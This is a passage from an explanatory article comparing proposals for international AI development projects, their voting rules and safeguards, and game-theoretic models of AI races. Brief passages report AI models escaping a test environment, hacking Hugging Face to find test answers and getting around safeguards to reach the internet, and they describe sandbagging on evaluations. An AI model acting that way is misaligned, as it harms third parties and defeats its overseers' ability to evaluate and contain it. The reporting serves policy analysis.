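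A LessWrong commenter suggested that GUARD might be more acceptable to industry if it sold shares and subscriptions, as companies do. But investors and customers would then press GUARD to release systems quickly, which is the kind of pressure *A Narrow Path* aims to remove.

### A science of intelligence

The rules in Phase 0 are rough because nobody can measure intelligence well or predict how much of it a given amount of computation will produce. Phase 2 addresses this problem. Miotti compares the current state of the field to the early study of temperature, when people judged heat by touch because they had no good thermometer. AI researchers could start by measuring how much of a salesperson's job a model can do. Miotti thinks governments would learn more from this than from exam-style tests, which developers often train their models to pass. With a mature theory, regulators could estimate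 where superintelligence begins and stop development well before that point.

Developers would also write precise specifications of what an AI must never do and try to prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, at considerable cost. Miotti would accept partial proofs at first, covering only the core components or assuming that the system has limited computing power and no internet access.

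Docker objected that technology often comes before theory, as when inventors built and improved steam engines long before physicists could explain them. Miotti agrees that companies can build AI without a theory, and that experiments on current systems are a good way to develop one. But engineers could learn from a factory explosion, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an AI accident that killed everyone.

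Wood supports this research and thinks it is urgent. Regulators would need its results as early as Phase 0, when they would have to judge what a new system could do before anyone switched it on.

### How GUARD differs from MAGIC

GUARD and MAGIC are both exclusive projects, but MAGIC would be the one place where work forbidden to everyone else could continue, whereas GUARD must also obey the prohibition on superintelligence. In *A Narrow Path*, that prohibition comes first, so governments could carry out Phase 0 even if they never agreed on a joint laboratory.

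| | MAGIC | GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | AGI, and more capable systems if each step proves safe | Transformative AI, but not superintelligence |
| Timing | Begins alongside a general halt, as the only exception | Begins after countries have restricted AI at home |
| Limits on others | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Safety conditions and licences, with the most advanced permitted research left to GUARD |
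| Oversight of others | MAGIC certifies the regulators, according to *Taking control* | A separate Commission monitors countries |
| Results | Members share what MAGIC has proved safe | Members share what GUARD has proved safe, sometimes through governments only |

The separate Commission improves on *Taking control*, in which Miotti and Wasil proposed that MAGIC regulate its own potential rivals. Because the Commission would inspect AI projects without building AI itself, it would have less to gain from keeping others out of the field.

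### Why would countries join?

In June 2025 Apart Research and ControlAI held a short research competition in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan, as an opponent would. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* preserves a summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed six of the plan's policies. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about AI capabilities, unfairness in the licensing system and no preparation for rare, extreme events. He also thought states needed more incentives to sign. He proposed oversight that begins when factories make the chips, and a moratorium on all general-purpose AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. Even then, he did not think anyone could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

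The competition's reviewer agreed about the incentives and singled out Phase 0. The reviewer also praised the entry for raising sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so could score below the remote-worker threshold.

The incentive problem comes from the order of the phases. Countries would have to restrict their developers in Phase 0, but GUARD would have nothing to share until some time in Phase 1. Miotti's answer, given before the competition, is that avoiding extinction is itself in every country's interest. That may persuade a government that already believes superintelligence would be fatal, but one that doubts it would see immediate restrictions in return for benefits that are far off.

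Another participant in the competition examined whether the plan would work in China's political system. Independent regulators are hard to establish under one-party rule, and local officials often protect the companies that bring them growth. During China's campaign against air pollution, the governments of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The participant suggested that the plan rely less on regulators' independence and more on verification, which has worked in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors operate alongside state agencies.

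The same participant warned that China has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, and might leave once it can make enough advanced chips itself. The proposed remedy was to offer rewards from the beginning, including prominent roles in GUARD and a promise to share the profits of any safe AGI. Offering those roles from the beginning would require setting up the GUARD laboratory sooner, closer to when the restrictions begin.

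## Who would own and govern other proposed joint projects?

The proposals for MAGIC and GUARD largely leave open who would be in charge. Later designs for joint projects are more specific, and a few name the owners and set voting rules, although most would let other developers keep working.

The most detailed proposal is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite network and gave its member states votes based on their use of it, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

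Two other designs would also start with the United States. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University describes an allied partnership between the US government, friendly democracies and leading companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes gradually merging the leading AI efforts into one global project.

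The remaining designs are for countries that fear depending on American or Chinese AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, calls these countries "bridge powers" and proposes that they build frontier AI together. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out a European version in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

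| Design | Members | Ownership | Voting | May others build frontier AI? | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; other countries and companies can buy in | US 52%, other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10%, for sale 23% | By equity, with two-thirds for major decisions | Only with the project's approval | Profits in proportion to equity; access for countries that comply |
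| Allied partnership | US, allied democracies, companies | Joint investment, no fixed shares | US decides after consulting the others | Yes at first, but the project could later get all the best chips | Access for participants, with the US first |
| Merged global project | A few countries and companies, then ideally every country | Left open | Left open, with wider consent for high-stakes decisions | Depends on the stage | Worldwide access, often to weaker versions |
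| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies outside the US and China | Shared funding and contributions in kind | Left open | Yes | Guaranteed access and licences |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, UK, Switzerland, Canada | A public body, with some private funding | Partly by investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions | Yes | Returns to members, licences |

### Intelsat for AGI

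MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence, which GUARD may never do.

MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, even though it makes most of the world's advanced chips, because having it as a founder would make China less likely to join. He assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy in later as an ordinary member.

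He concedes that this list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. But he argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI, because otherwise one country would probably decide everything.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that follow the project's rules whether or not they join, would share 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, to pay for successive training runs.

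Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, without the project's approval. The project could change this limit as algorithms improved. To get approval, a developer would have to let inspectors check that its model was not learning to meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill is mainly worried about AI that speeds up AI development, and less about model size.

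Unlike MAGIC's advocates, who wanted a halt first, MacAskill would accept faster development. His project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. He would "gladly trade" that for a developer far enough ahead to stop and start when it chose, because even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable at a critical moment. The plan takes on more risk early in the hope that the project will use its lead to be careful later, but a government with strong reasons to press on would hold a majority of the votes.

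### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could pass them even if all the other shareholders opposed them.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its core idea as giving other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day. MacAskill thinks this would make the project more acceptable in Washington and less likely to get stuck.

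However, he classes the most important decisions as major. These include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and changes to the project's treaty. They also include limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how an AI should behave. For instance, the members might require that the AI never be loyal to a single country or person.

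A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52 per cent, too little to pass one alone. The eight other founders would add 15 per cent, bringing the total to 67 per cent, just enough to pass a measure without anyone else. The United States could block anything, because all the other shareholders combined would have only 48 per cent.

But companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and the project left their shares out of the count, the American 52 points would make up 67.5 per cent of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds. The United States could then take major decisions alone as well. Even 22 of the 23 points would be enough.

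There is also some doubt about the 10 per cent for countries in good standing. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and doesn't list it among the benefits for countries that merely comply. If the whole 10 per cent went without votes, the American share would rise further:

| Who votes | Points in the count | US share |
|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | 100 | 52% |
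| All except holders of the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except companies holding the full 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

The last row could also describe the project on its first day, before it had sold any shares. MacAskill does not say whether non-voting shares count towards the total when voting percentages are calculated. If they do, the United States keeps 52 per cent and always needs votes from others to make a major decision.

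The main text of the proposal has a second safeguard that applies no matter who buys the shares. At least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must agree to any major decision, and New Zealand counts as much as Germany. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision.

This is the real check on American power, but it is missing from the draft treaty in the appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision. If governments signed the treaty as drafted, companies bought the 23 per cent and their shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States could decide alone what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to rewrite the treaty. MacAskill says that many of the specifics are surely wrong, and this one is easy to correct. The omission matters to the other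 eight founders because almost all of their formal power depends on this one clause.

### Kill switches and divided weights

A vote would restrain the United States only if the US government accepted the result. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and MacAskill worries that the government might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. He proposes two physical safeguards against this.

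Each data centre would have a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could shut down a data centre alone or several would have to act together. If any one of the nine governments could use the switch, it would be a strong defence against a seizure, but each government could also hold up the project over an unrelated quarrel.

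If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Major decisions require the same six-of-nine majority, so the allies could back up a refusal by withholding their parts. It is unclear whether the voting rule or the encryption would stop a determined American government.

MacAskill intends all of this to be temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that came first.

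### What would countries outside the project get?

To be in good standing, a country must not have trained models above the limit without permission or attacked the project's members, for instance through hacking. It could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in products that AI had developed. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

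The project would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries and half according to population. Nigeria, with nearly 3 per cent of the world's people, would hold a stake of about 0.17 per cent if every country qualified. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year, Nigeria would receive roughly $1.7 billion, or $7 per Nigerian. The American share of that profit would be about $1,500 per American, although Americans would have paid for their stake.

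That is more definite than anything in the MAGIC or GUARD proposals. But the project itself would decide which countries were in good standing, and a country that lost its status would have no other supplier of frontier AI.

### Is Belfield's partnership exclusive?

Belfield models his proposal on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme. The United States led it, and allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia shared the cost in return for contracts and access. He notes that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

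Belfield's partnership would give allies less formal power than MacAskill's. He considers several voting systems, including consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution. He expects Washington to reject them all because they could lead to deadlock or leave the US outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. Allies could complain, and if that failed they could withdraw their money, engineers and chip-making equipment. This would give them some influence as long as the project needed what they supplied.

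Governments would first pay for a non-exclusive pilot, in which the partnership would build a large computing cluster and train one frontier model while companies carried on with their own. If the pilot went well, the members would invest in a larger cluster, then decide again whether to invest in the next one.

Rivals would lose their place at the frontier only in the fourth of five phases. Belfield rejects a ban on private training and instead proposes that chipmakers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps at some point only to the partnership. Other developers would get each generation of chips after the partnership had moved on to the next. They could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own. Belfield says this could reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

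So the partnership could become exclusive in practice without a law requiring it. But the monopoly would cover only the countries that depend on those chips. Belfield excludes China from the partnership because of the risk of espionage, and a Chinese developer with Chinese chips could continue. He hopes the partnership would later share evidence about its training runs with rivals to reassure them, as nuclear powers have done under arms control treaties.

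Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the debate is open. He acknowledges that the change would concentrate power further, but thinks the rising cost of training is doing that anyway.

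### Merging the existing developers

Brundage wants many countries and companies to pool their efforts in a civilian project well ahead of everyone else. Its members would first build data centres secure against even the most capable governments, then agree on how to make AI safe, and only then combine their computing power and methods to build AI far more intelligent than humans. Finally, they would distribute this AI around the world, often as weaker versions of the best models.

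The members would begin with small commitments, so that nobody has to take a large risk before the others do. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed.

Brundage says competing with this project "may or may not be" legal, depending on how far things have gone. Early on, some countries might not have joined, and no international law would require them to stop. He relies mainly on the project's lead. If the project had most of the computing power and the best engineers, a reckless competitor couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety.

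Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could concentrate power and make things much worse. He proposes that one project hold the technology while many people share control of it. Governments and the public might help write the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. The largest decisions would need especially wide approval, as amendments to the US constitution do.

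Brundage points out that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to delay the joint project while its own caught up, a problem that MacAskill's voting shares don't address. He doesn't set voting shares himself, but he suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in a rival project. He also leaves open which results the project would give away and which its companies could sell, and those terms would largely determine whether the companies took part.

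### The case for a laboratory without Washington

Abecassis and colleagues base their proposal on a different worry, that a mid-sized country must choose between dependency and weakness. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. If a mid-sized country buys AI from one of the two leaders, it becomes dependent on a supplier that might cut it off, copy its data or raise the price. If it uses less AI, it falls behind.

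Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give an example in *Access is Not Safety*. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July, after its stated reason had proved overstated. No European government had any say in the order, which for more than two weeks deprived European defenders of a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did.

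Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University who also worked on the Blueprint, and Andersson Lipcsey use the case to argue for a multinational partnership. They add that buying access would not be enough even if it were reliable. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. Members of a partnership, unlike customers, would have a say in how models are trained and contained.

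The cut-off is strong evidence that access can depend on a single government's decision. But it supports having a second supplier rather than a single one controlled by the United States, because a country excluded from Intelsat for AGI would have no alternative. The allies would again rely on the founders' right to refuse for protection, since MacAskill treats both deployment and a country's standing as major decisions.

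A bridge-power laboratory wouldn't end the dependency either. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power they propose would in practice come from American chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth of America's working AI computing power, and they expect a substantial gap until at least 2030. Members could combine their computing power using new methods that let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these methods at the scale of the largest models.

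The cost of such a laboratory is also hard to estimate. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 and about $21 billion for the computers. They warn that their method is unreliable and note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If he is even roughly right, pooling budgets will not be enough to keep up.

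The Blueprint says little about governance. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might receive licences in proportion. Appointed leaders would run the laboratory under the oversight of the member states. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding governments to decide on shares and a voting rule. They do not claim a monopoly for the partnership, which they say "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful.

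### The European plan

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a board with one political representative from each member country. Each country would nominate its own representative, and the others would have to approve the nominee by a supermajority. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director and could dismiss them. It would also approve large increases in the scale of AI systems, but would stay out of daily management.

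Two panels of independent experts would advise the board. One would audit whether the institution was keeping to its mission and publish part of its findings, and the other would examine plans to enlarge or release models. Companies could advise but not vote. The founders would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later might start as partial members, without votes or access to the most sensitive work.

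Petropoulos and colleagues, unlike MacAskill, give no percentages, so readers can't tell which countries could win or block a vote. Their "Responsible Governance Plan" would set out in advance which extra checks would apply once AI reached certain capabilities, so that members wouldn't have to invent them in a crisis. No outside body would oversee the board, so voters in the member countries would have to hold their own representatives to account.

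The budget comes from an earlier report by the same think tank, *CERN for AI*, in which Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated €30–35 billion over three years. They proposed treating members as shareholders, on terms that favour smaller countries but still reward larger ones for investing more. So far the EU has announced a more modest research initiative, RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of its plan if the EU designs it properly.

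### One more competitor

The European and bridge-power plans would add a frontier developer to the existing ones, which fits their argument against monopoly. Juijn and colleagues complain that between one and five companies may determine the course of AI, and that a few chief executives can act as they please. A public laboratory would give governments and businesses another supplier, and researchers who dislike the companies another place to work. It could also pursue safer methods that companies neglect because they all follow much the same approach.

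Adding a joint laboratory would not remove the reason for racing. If it entered a field of three competing companies, each company would have one more rival that might overtake it, and the laboratory would have three rivals of its own. Juijn and colleagues say that the race has led companies to cut corners on safety. Yet they also warn that Europe is running out of time to catch up, and Abecassis and colleagues write of a closing window that calls for rapid action. A laboratory founded with that urgency would also be under pressure to hurry.

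Its supporters reply that a public laboratory has no shareholders demanding quick profits and could start a "race to the top", in which companies have to become safer and more open to keep their customers and staff. That might happen if buyers will wait for trustworthy AI. But governments can be as impatient as shareholders, particularly when they want AI for defence, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default.

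The closer the new laboratory gets to the leading developers, the more it adds to the race. If it stays well behind, it will hardly worry them, but its members will still need American models for the most demanding work. Getting close enough to end that need would also make the leaders hurry. The merged project and the allied partnership would avoid this problem if they succeeded, because they would absorb existing developers and reduce the number of competitors. Until then, Belfield's pilot would add another frontier project to the existing ones.

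Belfield thinks US allies could use the prospect of their own project to win a proper place in an American one, since they control much of the chip supply chain. MacAskill lists similar threats, including an "Airbus for AGI" whose members might cut corners, race faster or sell model weights to China. These threats would influence the US government because carrying them out would make the race more dangerous. If the bargaining failed, the allies would have to either back down or carry out their threats.

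## Would one developer be safer than several?

The main safety argument for an exclusive project is that a developer without rivals has no reason to race. The heads of the leading companies accept much of this argument. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*, Hassabis answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

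Six months later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would let everyone slow down together. They did not ask for the companies to merge, so someone can accept the argument about racing without wanting a single developer.

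Even a company that fears catastrophe may refuse to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, used rough numbers to explain why. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it leads, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. It would then expect stopping alone to make everyone less safe, and if every company thinks it is the careful one, none will stop.

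### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's AI matters.

Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

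A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if µ is 1, and a tenth of the gap if µ is 10.

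Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. On the other side, the team has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

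s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. Each chooses s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5 and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The formulas also cover teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and teams that know everyone's. With hostility still at its maximum, the chances of disaster are:

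| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ = 10, two teams can cause a disaster only if both have a capability below 2, a 4 per cent chance. With five teams, a disaster is possible only if all five are below 5, a 3 per cent chance, and even then the winner tends to be fairly careful. At this level of hostility, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 7.3.

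In the first formula, hostility (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving the hostility between teams reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. For example, four teams with e = 0.5 are as safe as two with e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams. An agreement to share the profits of AI might therefore achieve some of what a merger would.

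The model measures only the danger that competition adds and can't show that a single developer would be safe. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, so it would choose s = 1, which the model defines as no chance of disaster. In reality, a careful team could still make a fatal mistake.

### Do newer models change the result?

The economist Li Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of developers by a different argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market but gives safety researchers less time. A catastrophe would ruin every lab, but each considers only its own loss,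 so with three labs, each ignores two-thirds of the damage its speed could do to the industry.

In Gan's main example, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan tuned the strength of competition to fit an assumed racing speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. When the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, competition explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule.

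In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If every extra lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The common rule matters more for the choice between one developer and several, because it binds three separate labs without requiring them to merge. Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the same safe pace, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they published. The result still casts some doubt on MAGIC's approach, which would try to end the race through secrecy.

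Fudenberg and Koh compare one firm with two more directly. In their model, a firm earns more as its technology improves and less as its rival's does, while each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm continues as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the risk. For example, it would continue if another month of work would raise its future profits by 2 per cent and carried a 1 per cent risk of disaster. A monopolist stops no later than two competing firms would, but it still puts everyone at risk until continuing would no longer raise its expected profits.

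How much further two firms go depends on how quickly each sees the other stop. If each notices immediately, they reach a point where stopping is safe, because each knows that the other will see it and stop too. In several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the earliest and latest possible stopping points are close together, so a monopoly would add little safety. But both firms may carry on until disaster is certain if they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

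Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their model concerns information about how close rivals are. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind may cut safety to stay ahead. Here the leader learns whether a rival has stopped, and if it has, the leader can stop too without falling behind. Inspectors who could confirm a halt without revealing how advanced each lab was would be useful in both models.

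Better safety research may not end a race by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two firms can keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

Theorists also disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, however large the catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt the losers as much as the winner, so a country that holds back is no safer from its rival's mistake. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop together. In that model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A winner that avoids catastrophe gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

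Suppose two countries are evenly matched and one could be certain of winning by racing while the other paused. Racing would give it 0.85 on average, since a catastrophe is worth nothing, whereas pausing together would give each country 1 − W/2, where W is hostility, or what the loser stands to lose. Racing is the better choice only if W is above 0.3. A country that believes second place would be nearly as good as first should prefer the joint pause, while one that believes second place means subjugation will race. This again suggests that governments could work on reducing hostility without creating a monopoly.

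### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it.

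In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model behind it slightly underestimates the effect.

The delay covered only pretraining, so this is evidence but not proof that one company can achieve almost nothing while its rivals carry on. Lifland points out that Anthropic's other research would continue, and researchers can spend the six weeks improving methods they will use in January. An exclusive project that postponed one training run but kept its researchers at work might gain just as little.

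Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use its newest model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic will try 14 days, and he suggests that the law require 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. Lifland's estimates for the same proposal are similar. Both calculations suggest that the kind of research a company stops matters a great deal, whether or not it has rivals.

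Companies' statements about stopping altogether are stronger evidence about rivals. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is needed. Gan's model partly supports this view. If one lab adopts the safe pace, its rivals also slow down, but only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

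Developers can still show restraint while competing. Anthropic accepted a delay in model training, and OpenAI had postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position.

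Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much Anthropic had given up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If rivals are equally unsure, they have little reason to slow down in return. This is the problem of slow news in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

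### Could several developers be made safer?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the fair comparison is between one developer and several under good regulation. They agree that merging Western projects would probably reduce racing among them, but think the improvement might be small because governments could also slow several companies at once.

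Such rules would have to limit how fast labs develop AI. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In Gan's example, even requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed level, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

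The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes stricter measures, beginning with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could make companies devote all their computing power to serving customers. That would stop several developers from improving their models without merging the companies. An exclusive project would need a rule at least as strict for everyone outside it, so a government able to enforce the monopoly could probably also enforce a common limit on how fast developers advance.

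Competition can also reward safety. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. Anthropic calls its version of this the "Race to the Top". Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

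In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but doubts the strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, and that encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. He also thinks that the best current practices are far from good enough. Hadshar and Davidson's argument works only if customers can tell which system is safer. A business will notice if a model leaks its data, but it can't easily see whether a future version would deceive its developers, so the market rewards precautions against leaks much more than precautions against deception.

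A single project wouldn't necessarily end racing. Hadshar and Davidson note that teams inside it could compete, perhaps for computing power or for the right to train the next model. Teams that share the result should be less hostile to each other than rival companies are, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, less hostility leads teams to take fewer risks. But if each member government wanted its own scientists to succeed first, some of the hostility would return.

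### The cost of one team's mistakes

More developers mean more chances for one of them to make a fatal error. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of making one. The chance of at least one fatal error is then 10 per cent with a single developer and about 27 per cent with three. This is a reason to prefer a single developer even if several would not race each other.

However, several developers might each make fewer errors because they can check one another. In this example, three developers would be as safe as one if they caught about two-thirds of the fatal errors by checking one another's work. That would be hard for competitors who keep their best work secret. If they all use the same methods and so share the same blind spots, extra developers add less danger, but they are also less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

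Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single team might innovate less, and that fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. They are writing mainly about misconduct, but the same experts are also the most likely to spot an honest mistake. If one laboratory trained every frontier model, nobody could check whether a strange test result was unusual by running the same test on a comparable model from elsewhere. Its researchers might also spend years on one approach to safety without learning that a different one worked better.

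An outsider can help catch a developer's accident, as happened with OpenAI in July 2026. When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, that company detected and contained the attack by itself. According to Fortune (2026), it did so days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests. Hugging Face was the victim, not a competing frontier developer, but it had the skill to recognise the problem and a reason to report it. MAGIC's isolation from outside networks would prevent this kind of attack, but it would also leave only MAGIC's own staff able to notice when something went wrong.

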